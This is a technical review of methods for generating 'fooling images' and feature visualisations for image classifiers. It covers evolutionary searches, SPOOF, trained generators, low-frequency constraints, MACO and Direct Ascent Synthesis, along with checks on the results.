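| The same image gets a different confidence each time | Dropout that is still active | Switch to evaluation mode |
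| Confidence drops once the image is in a file | Rounding, lossy compression or resizing | Save without compression and continue the search from the rounded image |

### Evolution without gradients

Someone who can send images to a classifier but can't see its weights has no gradient to follow, but can still use an evolutionary search, which needs only the classifier's outputs. The search changes images at random and keeps the ones that score higher. Nguyen and colleagues used MAP-Elites, which looks for the best solution of each kind instead of a single best solution overall (Mouret and Clune, 2015, *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*).

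For fooling images, each kind is a class, and the program stores the highest-scoring image found so far for each one. In each round it picks a stored image at random, mutates it and runs the classifier on the result. The new image replaces the stored image of every class for which it scores higher. Each run of the classifier therefore tests an image against all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and an image that evolved for one class can become the starting point for another.

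The results depend heavily on the encoding, the way the program represents an image. Nguyen and colleagues' direct encoding stores every pixel value separately, and the values start as random static. Each value at first has a 10% chance of being mutated, and that rate halves every 1,000 generations. The images stay irregular because neighbouring pixels change independently.

Their indirect encoding uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. The program draws a picture by running the CPPN once for every pixel. The CPPN's units apply simple functions that give the picture its regularities. A bell curve applied to the horizontal coordinate makes the left and right halves mirror each other, and a sine wave applied to the vertical coordinate makes a pattern repeat down the page. Evolution changes the CPPN's weights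 and connections and gradually adds units, so a single mutation can alter the whole picture in a coordinated way. CPPNs can also draw recognisable things. On the website PicBreeder, where people choose which pictures survive, users had evolved images that both they and an ImageNet classifier could identify.

### Nguyen and colleagues' results

On MNIST, every run with direct encoding produced an unrecognisable image for each digit at a confidence of at least 99.99% in fewer than 50 generations. CPPN encoding needed only a few generations, and some of its images had features that suggest the digit, such as vertical bars for a 1.

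The search was harder on ImageNet, where the network was AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier. After 20,000 generations, directly encoded images had a median confidence of 21.59% across the 1,000 classes, although 45 classes had images at 99% or more. CPPN images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, close to AlexNet's median of 86.7% on photographs it classified correctly. Gradient ascent on AlexNet produced mostly unrecognisable images at 99.99% confidence.

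The low figure for direct encoding came from too little searching. The toy classifier shows that random changes to many separate pixels make slow progress because most of their effects cancel. *MAP-Elites with Descriptor-Conditioned Gradients and Archive Distillation into a Single Policy* (2023) also attributes the algorithm's slow convergence in high-dimensional problems to its undirected mutations. The mutation schedule may have slowed the search further. With 196,608 values per image, an initial rate of 10% changes about 20,000 of them. After 15,000 generations, repeated halving brings the expected number below one, so many of the later mutants would have been identical copies of their parents.

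Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original number of queries and with a larger number. With about 8,000 queries per class, direct encoding reached a median of 25.89% on AlexNet, close to the original result. With 50,000, it reached 99.91%.

The CPPN searches did worst on dogs and cats. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned these classes better because ImageNet contains so many pictures of them, or that the large number of similar breeds may make it hard to raise one breed's score without raising the others'. Kumano and colleagues used a different network and method, and their searches failed on nearly the same range of classes. This result fits either explanation.

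The CPPN images often contained something typical of their class, though people would not have named the class without a hint. The "starfish" image had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" image had red stitching on white. Separate runs produced different pictures for the same class, so many different features could trigger the same answer. Some images also fooled networks other than the one used to evolve them.

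Many of these pictures repeated one element. CPPNs produce repetition easily, so Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand to check whether they raised the network's confidence. In many images, the confidence dropped slightly. They concluded that networks tend to learn local features more than the overall structure of objects, since a photograph rarely shows a fox with several pairs of ears. The result does suggest that the extra copies raised confidence when they should have lowered it. But the drops were small, the editing was manual, and the test gives little evidence about how the network treats a photograph of one complete object.

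### Changing only a few pixels

Kumano and colleagues objected that earlier fooling images still contained traces of their class, such as the baseball's stitching. They therefore restricted the search to "sparse fooling images", which have a single background colour and a few altered pixels. Their program kept 500 candidates, each a list of pixel positions and colours. It made each new candidate by adding half the difference between two existing candidates to a third. The new candidate replaced an old one if the classifier gave it a higher confidence for the target class.

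On CIFAR10, changing five pixels was often enough to produce a confident answer. In one network, it raised the confidence that a plain black image was a "plane" from 0% to 99%. The search failed completely for other combinations of colour and class, and no blue image with up to 125 altered pixels became a "car". This was a limitation of the search, because a second method that used gradients did find blue images that the network classified as cars.

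Kumano and colleagues also worked out when such images must exist for a linear classifier. On a black canvas, the best $k$ pixels to turn white are those with the largest positive weights, and the image reaches confidence $M$ if those weights add up to at least $\ln\frac{M}{1-M}$. In the toy classifier, where every positive weight is 0.05, reaching a confidence of 0.9 requires 44 of the 784 pixels to be white. Fewer would be enough if some weights were much larger than others.

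Their ImageNet searches mostly failed when they used five pixels, or 0.01% of the image. But a longer search, with ten pixels on a grey background, produced an image that ResNet-50 classified as a centipede with 91% confidence. Gupta and colleagues overlook this case when they write that the method failed on ImageNet.

SPOOF, the search in which Gupta and colleagues change one random colour value at a time and keep only improvements, has no fixed limit on the number of pixels and no population of candidates. These are the results after 50,000 queries for each of the 1,000 classes, combined over five random seeds:

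| Network | Median confidence | Mean confidence | Classes fooled | Median share of pixels changed | Hours for all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.85% | 75.42% | 89.12% | 2.35% | 0.20 |
| ResNet-50 | 98.02% | 79.53% | 96.04% | 1.25% | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.61% | 99.41% | 100.00% | 3.62% | 1.65 |

Only ViT-B/16 was easy for SPOOF to fool for nearly every class, although the median confidences are similar for all three networks. Half the classes have a confidence at or above the median, so we can calculate from the means that the other half average at most about 54% for AlexNet and 61% for ResNet-50. A class can also count as fooled in the "classes fooled" column without high confidence. In the same experiments, direct encoding with the smaller budget fooled 65.40% of classes on AlexNet at a median confidence of 25.89%.

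The small number of changed pixels partly reflects the length of the search. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so 50,000 tries test each pixel about once on average. The percentages of pixels changed therefore roughly show how often a random change helped. On MNIST, where the images are tiny, SPOOF reached 99.68% confidence after changing 21.08% of the pixels.

Some statements in *SPOOF* don't quite match its tables. The figure of fewer than 3% of pixels changed holds for the average over the three networks, but not for ViT-B/16. *SPOOF* also describes ResNet-50 as strongly resistant to searches from a black canvas, which is hard to reconcile with a median of 98.02%. Elsewhere it describes searches from random static this way, which is probably the intended claim. The computing time was 47 to 369 times lower than for CPPN evolution with the same number of queries, but only about 4 to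 10 times lower than for direct encoding. On AlexNet, both evolutionary methods reached a higher median than SPOOF when they had 50,000 queries per class.

The networks in the table were trained in the usual way. Nguyen and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues each retrained networks on fooling images, with mixed success.

### Training a generator

All of these methods have to search again for each new image. A generator avoids this because, once trained, it can produce any number of images. It is a second network that turns random numbers and a code for the class into an image. Suhail and Sethi (2024), in *Network Inversion of Convolutional Neural Nets*, train one against a frozen classifier. The generator produces an image, the classifier labels it, and backpropagation carries the error through the classifier to adjust the generator's weights, rather than the pixels of a single image as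 in gradient ascent.

The obvious loss function is the cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the requested class. Used alone, it made the generator produce only a narrow set of images, because repeating one successful image satisfies the loss as well as drawing many different ones. To counter this, Suhail and Sethi fed the generator a random list of probabilities, whose largest entry marks the class, instead of a class label. They also applied heavy dropout inside the generator and penalised images whose features in the classifier were too similar.

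One term of their loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured how far the classifier's probabilities were from that random list. A list with 0.4 as its largest entry therefore asked for an image with a confidence of only 0.4. In *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025), they replaced the random list with one that has a 1 for the chosen class and 0 everywhere else. With $p$ as this list and $q$ as the classifier's output, the divergence becomes

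$$\sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i} = -\log q_y ,$$

which is the cross-entropy again. The two terms then push in the same direction, towards a confidence of one. The loss also gained a term that encourages the features of the images to be independent of each other.

The method produced images that the classifiers labelled with near-perfect confidence for all ten classes of MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), SVHN and CIFAR10. Suhail and Sethi show examples with their confidences, but they report no average confidence or success rate and did not measure how far the images lie from the training data. The description of the counterfeits as distinctly different from the data is therefore based on how the examples look, and their earlier paper notes that generated images may occasionally resemble training images. They used small classifiers, and it remains to be shown that the method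 works as well with 1,000 classes and full-sized photographs.

Another approach starts with a generator that has already learned to produce realistic images. *Fooling machine learning models* (Hu and Pang, 2025) uses pre-trained generative adversarial networks to find out-of-distribution images that a classifier gets wrong. These images look more natural, but it can be unclear which parts come from the classifier and which from the generator, a problem that *Feature Visualization* notes for learned constraints in general. Suhail and Sethi's generator largely avoids this problem because it learns only from the classifier's responses.

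### Choosing a method

Gradient ascent is the natural first choice for anyone with access to the weights. One forward and one backward pass give the slope for all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image. Estimating them by changing one value at a time would take 150,528 additional queries for each step, three times SPOOF's limit for an entire class.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Diversity of results |
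|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Gradients | One forward and one backward pass per step | One image per run, with variation from different starting noise |
| MAP-Elites, direct encoding | Probabilities of all classes | 1.9 to 6.4 hours for 1,000 classes at 50,000 queries each | Dense static |
| MAP-Elites, CPPN encoding | Probabilities of all classes | 74 to 78 hours for the same number of queries | Regular patterns that differ widely between runs |
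| SPOOF | Probability of the target class | 0.2 to 1.7 hours for the same number of queries | Scattered specks on a plain canvas |
| Trained generator | Gradients | A training run, then one pass per image | Many images per class if the generator doesn't collapse |

The hours are Gupta and colleagues' run times on Nvidia H200 processors. When gradients aren't available, SPOOF takes the least computation to find out whether a classifier can be confident about an almost empty image. CPPN evolution takes much more, but is worth it when the aim is to see which patterns trigger a class. Both methods need precise probabilities. If a service rounds its output to three decimals, the search can't detect a rise from 0.00001 to 0.00002 and may never get started.

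A generator is worth the effort when someone needs thousands of images, for example to study how they vary. For a handful, it is simpler to run gradient ascent on all the images together and penalise their similarity, as *Feature Visualization* does. It is also easy to restrict gradient ascent, for instance to patterns of low spatial frequency, by optimising their coefficients instead of the pixels.

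## Restricting the search to low frequencies and other constraints

Gradient ascent usually produces images that look like static when the only constraint is the valid range of pixel values. Researchers add constraints to test whether a classifier is also confident about smooth patterns, or to get images that people can interpret. These constraints shape the images, so they affect what one can conclude about the network.

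### Spatial frequency

The spatial frequency of a pattern is the number of light-dark cycles it completes across the image. In an image 224 pixels wide, vertical stripes with a frequency of 1 form one light half and one dark half. At the highest possible frequency, 112, light and dark columns of pixels alternate. Smooth skies and large shapes consist mostly of low frequencies, while sharp edges, fine texture and static need high ones.

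The Fourier transform describes any image as a sum of gratings, which are smooth stripe patterns of different frequencies and orientations:

$$F(u,v) = \sum_{a=0}^{N-1}\sum_{b=0}^{N-1} x_{a,b}\; e^{-2\pi i (ua+vb)/N}$$

Here $x_{a,b}$ is the pixel in column $a$ and row $b$ of a greyscale image $N$ pixels square, and $u$ and $v$ are the numbers of cycles across and down the image. Each $F(u,v)$ is a complex number whose magnitude gives the strength of the grating and whose phase gives the position of its light bars. The inverse transform adds the gratings together and recovers the image exactly.

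*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), a close relative of the Fourier transform that also underlies JPEG compression. The DCT turns an image of $d$ by $d$ pixels into $d$ by $d$ real coefficients, with the lowest frequencies in the top left corner. Keeping the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction keeps one coefficient in 64. A pattern that uses all coefficients equally therefore has more than 98% of its energy outside that corner, and it looks like static. In photographs, by contrast, the energy per coefficient is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the frequency, so a coefficient at ten times the frequency typically has a hundredth of the energy.

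### Where the noise comes from

Some of the high-frequency noise in optimised images comes from the network's architecture. A convolution moves a small grid of weights across the image, often two pixels at a time to make the output smaller. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) explain in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* that backpropagation through such a layer can create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. If the grid is three pixels wide and moves by two, it covers every second pixel twice and the rest once. In two dimensions, some pixels therefore receive four contributions to their gradient and others only one. Several such layers can compound the effect.

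Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, has a similar effect. Backpropagation sends the whole gradient to that value's position and zero to its neighbours. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured the frequencies in the gradient at each layer of a ResNet50 and found a jump in high-frequency power at each max-pooling step. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly, reduced it. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, so this part of the noise does not reflect anything the network has learned.

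Architecture only partly explains the high-frequency patterns. The toy linear classifier has no pooling or convolution, yet its most effective picture is static because its weights change sign at random from pixel to pixel. Whatever their origin, high-frequency patterns raise the probability of the target class, so the network really is sensitive to them. *Feature Visualization* names strided convolutions and pooling as an important part of the cause but leaves the full explanation open.

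### Hard limits

A hard limit excludes high frequencies entirely. For an image $d$ pixels square, Guo and colleagues choose a ratio $r$, optimise only the $rd$ by $rd$ discrete cosine transform (DCT) coefficients in the top left corner, and hold the others at zero. The gradient is easy to compute because the inverse transform is linear. The program applies the DCT to the pixel gradient and drops every coefficient above the cut-off. For a colour image 224 pixels square, $r = 1/8$ leaves 2,352 of the 150,528 coefficients to optimise.

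One can also optimise a small picture and enlarge it before passing it to the classifier. Smooth interpolation removes most high frequencies, whereas repeating each pixel produces square blocks whose sharp edges contain them.

Clipping can break a hard frequency limit without anyone noticing. If the gratings add up to a pixel value of 1.3 and the program cuts it to 1, the smooth wave gets a flat top with corners, which contain frequencies above the cut-off. The tanh formula also adds some of these high frequencies. It is safer to reduce the contrast of the whole pattern until every value fits, and then check the spectrum of the saved image.

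### Soft pressure

Soft methods discourage high frequencies without ruling them out. The oldest penalise them directly. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and the search maximises the class score minus a multiple of that sum. The search can instead blur the image slightly after every step, which *Feature Visualization* shows to be equivalent to a frequency-dependent penalty on each Fourier component. Both methods weaken edges that the network may need to recognise an object. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves its edges, reduces this problem a little.

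Random transformations are less direct. Before each step the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly, so that only patterns that survive these changes keep growing. A shift of one pixel turns the finest grating into its own negative but hardly alters a grating with a frequency of 1. For a linear classifier, the average score over random shifts $t$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\sum_i w_i\, x_{i-t}\Big] = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_t[w_{i+t}]\; x_i ,$$

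if we ignore the borders. Shifting the image at random therefore has the same effect on the search as blurring the classifier's weights.

Two papers describe this smoothing more generally. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that randomly perturbing the input acts as a low-pass filter on the gradient, where "frequency" means how rapidly the network's output varies as its input changes. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) points out that a smoothed gradient is clearer but may describe the original network less accurately.

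The third soft method is Fourier reparameterisation. Instead of pixels, the program optimises a set of coefficients $z$ and computes the image as

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(s \odot z),$$

where $s$ multiplies each coefficient by a factor that shrinks with frequency. Suppose the factor is one divided by the frequency. The chain rule applies it once when the program computes the gradient with respect to $z$, and the formula applies it again when the program builds the image. With plain gradient ascent, a grating of frequency 100 therefore grows 10,000 times more slowly than one of frequency 1 that has an equally large gradient. Adam roughly equalises the steps in $z$, which reduces the ratio to about 100.

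Because the factors are never zero, every image is still reachable and the maxima are unchanged. *Feature Visualization* therefore calls the method preconditioning, a change in how fast the search moves in each direction, and notes that high frequencies still form when the gradient keeps pointing towards them. Its pictures were made using both reparameterisation and random transformations, over 2,560 steps. The paper does not settle whether the method only speeds up the search or also leads it to different maxima.

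Both ideas are still in use. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2026) builds its images from Fourier coefficients with an adjustable decay factor. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) optimises images to excite the face-selective region in a model of brain responses. When the search started at 64 by 64 pixels and moved up to 256 in two steps, the target region's response was 13.33 times the average of the other regions, compared with 3.59 times when the search started at full resolution. The suggested reason is that the search settles on an overall layout before it can exploit fine texture.

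A soft preference for low frequencies can fail on newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, used the standard Fourier reparameterisation to produce images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes on a vision transformer. The average spectrum of these images had much more energy at high frequencies than that of photographs. The researchers did not observe this in older networks such as VGG. Because the method doesn't guarantee low-frequency images, anyone describing an image as low-frequency should measure its spectrum.

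### What a limit measures in the toy classifier

When each pixel of the toy classifier's input could move by 0.25 from mid-grey, the best picture reached a logit gap of 9.8. Now suppose all pixels in each 4-by-4 block must have the same value. The 784 pixels then form 49 blocks, and each block's effective weight is the sum of its 16 pixel weights, each +0.05 or −0.05.

If the signs are random, most of that sum cancels. Its average magnitude is about 0.157 instead of 0.8, so the best gap is about 49 × 0.25 × 0.157 = 1.9 and the confidence is 0.87. If all the weights within a block share a sign, nothing cancels and the gap stays at 9.8. Both classifiers are equally easy to push to near-certainty when the search is unrestricted. The restriction shrinks the gap only for the classifier with random signs, and the size of the reduction shows how much of a classifier's sensitivity lies outside the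 permitted patterns.

For the classifier with random signs, larger blocks lower the best result steadily:

| Block width in pixels | Free values | Best logit gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 9.8 | 0.9999 |
| 2 | 196 | 3.7 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 49 | 1.9 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 16 | 1.1 | 0.75 |

Confidence is a good measure here only because the image is small. With 196,608 inputs and the same weights, the largest logit gap is about 2,460 with free pixels and about 480 with 4 by 4 blocks. Both give a confidence indistinguishable from 1, even though the blocks reduce the gap by four fifths. For images of realistic size, better measures are the logit gap itself or the smallest contrast that reaches a fixed confidence, which in this example is about five times as large for blocks as for free pixels.

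The block limit removes high frequencies, but it also reduces the number of free values from 784 to 49. To separate these effects, we can divide the pixels into 49 randomly scattered groups of 16 and require every pixel in a group to have the same value. The classifier with random signs again reaches about 1.9. The one whose signs agree within blocks also reaches only about 1.9, compared with 9.8 when the groups are compact blocks. So if low-frequency patterns do better than other patterns with the same number of free values, the classifier is especially sensitive to low frequencies.

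### How sensitive real networks are to low frequencies

Guo and colleagues ran a sweep of this kind on adversarial examples. They started from ImageNet photographs, used Carlini and Wagner's attack to look for a small change that made the classifier give any wrong answer, and restricted the change to low frequencies:

| Ratio $r$ | Free values | Mean squared change per pixel | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
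| 1 (no limit) | 150,528 | 0.0000278 | 100% |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 0.0000694 | 100% |
| 1/16 | 588 | 0.000161 | 95.5% |
| 1/32 | 147 | 0.000156 | 56.0% |

The attack still succeeded every time when it could change only one coefficient in 64, and the squared change was only 2.5 times larger. For a linear classifier, the smallest squared change that closes a given gap is inversely proportional to the sum of the squared weights on the permitted coefficients. If sensitivity were spread evenly across the coefficients, the squared change would have been 64 times larger. A factor of 2.5 corresponds to about 40% of the total squared weight in 1.6% of the coefficients. This is only a rough estimate, because deep networks aren't linear and the attack may not find the smallest change, but low frequencies clearly have much more than an even share of the sensitivity.

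A test with random noise supports this. Guo and colleagues added noise of fixed strength to 1,000 photographs and counted how often a ResNet-50 changed its answer. Noise restricted to $r = 1/8$ changed the answer most often, and unrestricted noise least often.

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested whether the advantage of low-frequency perturbations comes from their frequency or from searching fewer dimensions. They made adversarial examples by repeated gradient steps, restricting the change to low-frequency, middle-frequency, high-frequency or randomly chosen DCT coefficients. All four sets were the same size. For images 299 pixels wide, for example, a set of 128 by 128 coefficients kept about 18% of the total. The low-frequency set always had the highest success rate, so a smaller search space can't explain its advantage.

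Low-frequency changes did better than unrestricted ones mainly against defended networks, such as those trained on inputs perturbed to cause errors (adversarial training). Low-frequency changes fooled these networks about as easily as undefended ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the defences had reduced vulnerability only at higher frequencies. The low-frequency limit weakened direct attacks on undefended networks, and it didn't help changes made for one undefended network fool another.

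Whether the limit helps also depends on image size. Sharma and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network on CIFAR10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. Every reduction in the number of coefficients lowered the success rate, from 54.6% with all of them to 26.5% with 4 by 4 coefficients. Images that small have too narrow a range of frequencies for the limit to help.

### Low-frequency fooling images

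Both of these experiments made small changes to photographs. *Generating adversarial examples in the harsh conditions* (Wujunde, 2019) applied frequency constraints to fooling images and measured transfer, which is how often an input optimised on one network receives the same label from another. The idea was that high-frequency noise reflects the structure of one particular network, so images without it should transfer to other networks.

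Wujunde optimised images for the class "starfish" on VGG19, a convolutional network, and gave them to four other ImageNet networks and to Clarifai, a commercial classification service. The table gives the percentage of images that received the intended label:

| Method | Inception-v3 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Random shifts, rotations and scaling | 67 | 79 | 74 | 76 | 51 |
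| Fourier reparameterisation | 72 | 76 | 83 | 75 | 62 |
| Both of these | 78 | 81 | 78 | 83 | 67 |
| CPPN trained by gradient | 96 | 94 | 91 | 93 | 86 |
| CPPN evolved without gradients | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A CPPN computes colours from coordinates, so a simple one can only produce fairly smooth pictures. Backpropagation through VGG19 adjusted the CPPN's weights in the fifth row, and evolution adjusted them in the last row.

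The jump from 1 or 2% to at least 67% on the four networks is far too large to be chance. The smaller differences are less certain because the rates come from 100 randomly selected samples. At a true rate of 80%, the usual margin of error for 100 images is about eight percentage points, so the table doesn't show whether shifts or Fourier coefficients work better. It also covers only one target class, starfish, which Wujunde chose because other objects rarely resemble one. That choice prevents accidental successes, but the results might differ for a dog breed.

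Smoothness alone is not enough to make an image transfer, because the evolved CPPN images in the last row are smooth too, yet they almost never transferred. Perhaps the evolutionary search found weaker or more accidental cues in VGG19 than the gradient-based search did. The failure isn't universal, since Nguyen and colleagues had found some evolved images that fooled a second network.

Sharma and colleagues' results are a further reason for caution. They found no benefit from low frequencies when changes to photographs had to transfer between ordinary networks, and all four networks in Wujunde's test appear to have been ordinary. The results may differ because changes to a fooling image can cover the whole picture and have no size limit, which leaves room for large coloured shapes. Feature visualisation also uses random shifts and Fourier coefficients to make pictures readable. Some of Wujunde's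 images may therefore transfer because they contain features of real starfish, and an image that people recognise as a starfish is no longer a fooling image.

### Fixing the magnitudes

MACO, which stands for magnitude constrained optimisation, is Fel and colleagues' answer to the leak of high frequencies. It leaves all frequencies in the image but fixes the strength of each one. They compute the average Fourier magnitude $r$ over a set of natural images and let the search change only the phases $\varphi$:

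$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|$$

The objective $\mathcal{L}$ can be a class logit, and $\tau$ is a random transformation. In each of 256 steps, the program adds uniform noise of up to 0.1 and enlarges a random crop that covers a quarter of the image on average. High frequencies can no longer dominate the image because their total energy can't grow.

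A linear classifier shows how the method divides the work. If $W_k$ is the Fourier coefficient of the weights at frequency $k$, with phase $\theta_k$, the score of an image with $N$ by $N$ pixels is

$$\sum_i w_i x_i = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_k |W_k|\, r_k \cos(\varphi_k - \theta_k).$$

The score is highest when every $\varphi_k$ equals $\theta_k$. The resulting image takes its phases entirely from the classifier and its magnitudes entirely from the photographs. For the toy classifier with random signs, the phases are random too, so the image would be a cloudy pattern with a natural spectrum but no objects. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), which uses MACO, claims that the constraint keeps images within the distribution of natural images. That claim is too strong, because a natural spectrum is only one property of such images.

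Fel and colleagues chose to optimise the phase because people rely on it more than on magnitude. Oppenheim and Lim showed in 1981 that a picture combining the phases of one photograph with the magnitudes of another looked like the first. Classifiers don't necessarily behave the same way. Yıldırım (2026), in *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, found that two networks' predictions followed the phase only about 14% of the time after such a swap in the pixels, compared with more than 70% after the equivalent swap inside the networks. The search can still find phases that are effective for a classifier, but evidence about human vision is a weak reason to expect phase to matter most to it.

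In tests with 500 images for each of three networks, MACO did better than the older Fourier method. Six other classifiers assigned the intended label to between 48% and 97% of MACO's images, compared with 20% to 64% for the older method. In a study with 174 participants, Fel and colleagues showed people visualisations of a class unit and asked which of two partly covered photographs would activate it more. Participants gave better answers with MACO's images than with the older method's. Their answers with the older method did not differ significantly from those given with no visualisation.

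The ablation, in which Fel and colleagues removed one component after another, suggests that much of this gain comes from the random transformations. FID measures the distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones, so lower is better. The transparency mask hides the parts of the picture that the search hardly changed:

| Version, tested on FlexiViT | FID | Class logit |
|---|---|---|
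| MACO, complete | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| Without the transparency mask | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| Also without random crops | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| Also without noise | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Older Fourier method | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Older Fourier method without transformations | 312.5 | 12.4 |

With the transformations removed from both methods, MACO had a slightly worse FID than the older method. By this measure, fixing the magnitudes therefore does little for realism without the crops and noise. The logit rises as realism falls, so the most natural images are far from those that activate the network most. Fel and colleagues acknowledge as a related limit that a network may rely on spurious features that only an image with an unnatural spectrum would reveal.

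### Adding up many resolutions

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, build each image from components $P_r$ of every size from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 pixels:

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{224} \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

The program enlarges all components to full size, adds them up and uses tanh to keep the pixels between 0 and 1. It then adjusts all components at once so that CLIP gives the image a high similarity to a chosen text. At each of 100 steps, it averages the gradient over 32 copies of the image, each randomly shifted by up to 56 pixels and with noise added. The published examples mostly use three CLIP models together, although one is enough.

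This favours coarse patterns without ruling out fine ones, since the largest component alone can represent any image. A pattern with one cycle across the picture can grow in more than 200 of the components, while one that alternates from pixel to pixel can grow only in the largest. Coarse patterns therefore develop much faster, and a search of only 100 steps leaves little time for fine ones to develop.

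The resulting pictures include recognisable volcanoes, city streets and national flags, with an energy spectrum close to that of photographs. In the ablation, which consists of three example images, optimising pixels directly gave noise, adding several models and random transformations gave some structure, and adding the multiple resolutions gave a coherent picture. Fort and Whitaker also found that shifts and noise were crucial alongside the multiple resolutions. They give no scores for these comparisons, so it is hard to tell how much each part contributes.

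They also report that quality varies between runs and prompts, that some CLIP models work badly for no obvious reason, and that no complete theory explains why the method avoids noise. Many of the examples used extra prompts, for instance to discourage written words and encourage the look of computer-rendered scenes, so part of their appearance comes from these prompts.

### Where the realism comes from

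Fort and Whitaker conclude that models trained only to recognise images contain hidden generative abilities. A sceptic could reply that the constraint makes the images realistic and the network only steers them. Each view probably explains a different part of the result.

The content has to come from the network and the prompt, because the same constraint, a sum of resolutions, produces a volcano for one caption and Cambridge on a winter night for another. The smoothness and the natural spectrum come at least partly from the constraint. Fort and Whitaker reasonably treat the spectrum as evidence that their method leads to natural images, but it is weak evidence about CLIP because the method favours coarse patterns from the start.

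The coherence of whole objects and scenes is harder to explain. Many different images produce nearly the same output from a network, and some look natural while most look like noise. A constraint changes which of these images the search reaches. A successful picture shows that the network's gradient contains enough information to guide a constrained search from a blank image to a recognisable volcano. That is a substantial finding, but it does not show that the network distinguishes volcanoes from noise, because without the constraint it scores noise just as highly.

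Experiments with untrained networks show why this needs testing. In *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016) gave VGG random weights, recorded its activations for a photograph and optimised random noise until it produced the same activations. The reconstructions were better than those from the trained network, and textures made by a similar method looked almost like the originals. A network that has learned nothing about images can therefore produce impressive pictures. But the photograph supplied the target in these experiments, so they don't show that an untrained network could turn a class name into a picture.

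### Controls for a constrained search

The most informative control is to repeat the search on a network with the same architecture but random weights, keeping the constraint, transformations, number of steps, starting image and all other settings the same. Researchers can then compare the spectra and FID of the two sets of images and ask people to choose the intended class from a list. If both sets have natural spectra but people can name the class only in images from the trained network, the spectrum comes from the constraint and the content from training. If images from the untrained network also contain coherent shapes, the claim about hidden generative abilities is weaker. Fort and Whitaker don't report this control.

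A single cut-off is also a poor basis for a claim about low frequencies, because the result depends on which cut-off is chosen. Experiments should instead vary the cut-off from no limit to only a few coefficients, and plot either the logit gap or the contrast needed to reach a fixed confidence. A second curve, using the same number of coefficients chosen at random, as in Sharma and colleagues' experiment, shows how much of the decline comes from having fewer free values. Both curves need the same contrast limit, and each point needs several starting images, because a poor result may only mean that the search got stuck.

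Transfer and human recognition are worth plotting separately against the cut-off, because they may peak at different cut-offs from the logit. A constraint can also be too strong. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) applied Direct Ascent Synthesis to a vision-language model, and they warn that the method's constraints may hide real knowledge that doesn't take the form they favour. A constrained search that finds no recognisable picture is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the corresponding features.

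## Checking what has been found

When a search finds an image that a network classifies with 99.9% confidence, the result applies only to that image and that network. Separate checks are needed to find out whether the image is far from the training data, whether people can recognise it, and whether another run or another network would give a similar result. One check can't replace another, because an image unlike any photograph can still be recognisable, and an unrecognisable image can fool only a single set of weights.

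### Distance from the training data

The simplest check is to find the training images with the smallest pixel-by-pixel difference from the result. This measure favours plain images. Suppose each pixel varies across photographs with variance $\sigma^2$. The squared difference between two unrelated photographs then averages $2\sigma^2$ per pixel, but between a photograph and the average training image it averages only $\sigma^2$. The average image, which is close to uniform grey, is therefore nearer to a typical photograph than another photograph is. Gradient searches often start from the average image, so a result that has hardly changed from it can seem close to the training data. The measure can also make a near-copy of a training image seem far from the data, since shifting a finely textured photograph by one pixel may change its pixel values a great deal.

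An optimised image's distance from the training data needs a baseline. Researchers can compute the same distance for photographs the network did not train on and report where the optimised image falls among them.

Another option is to compare late-layer activations instead of pixels. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, and gives more weight to directions in which training images vary little. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested whether this distance could pick out dogs. A random dog image scored as further from the training data than a random image of the training classes only 53.7% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Classifying the training images had not required features that separate dogs from cats.

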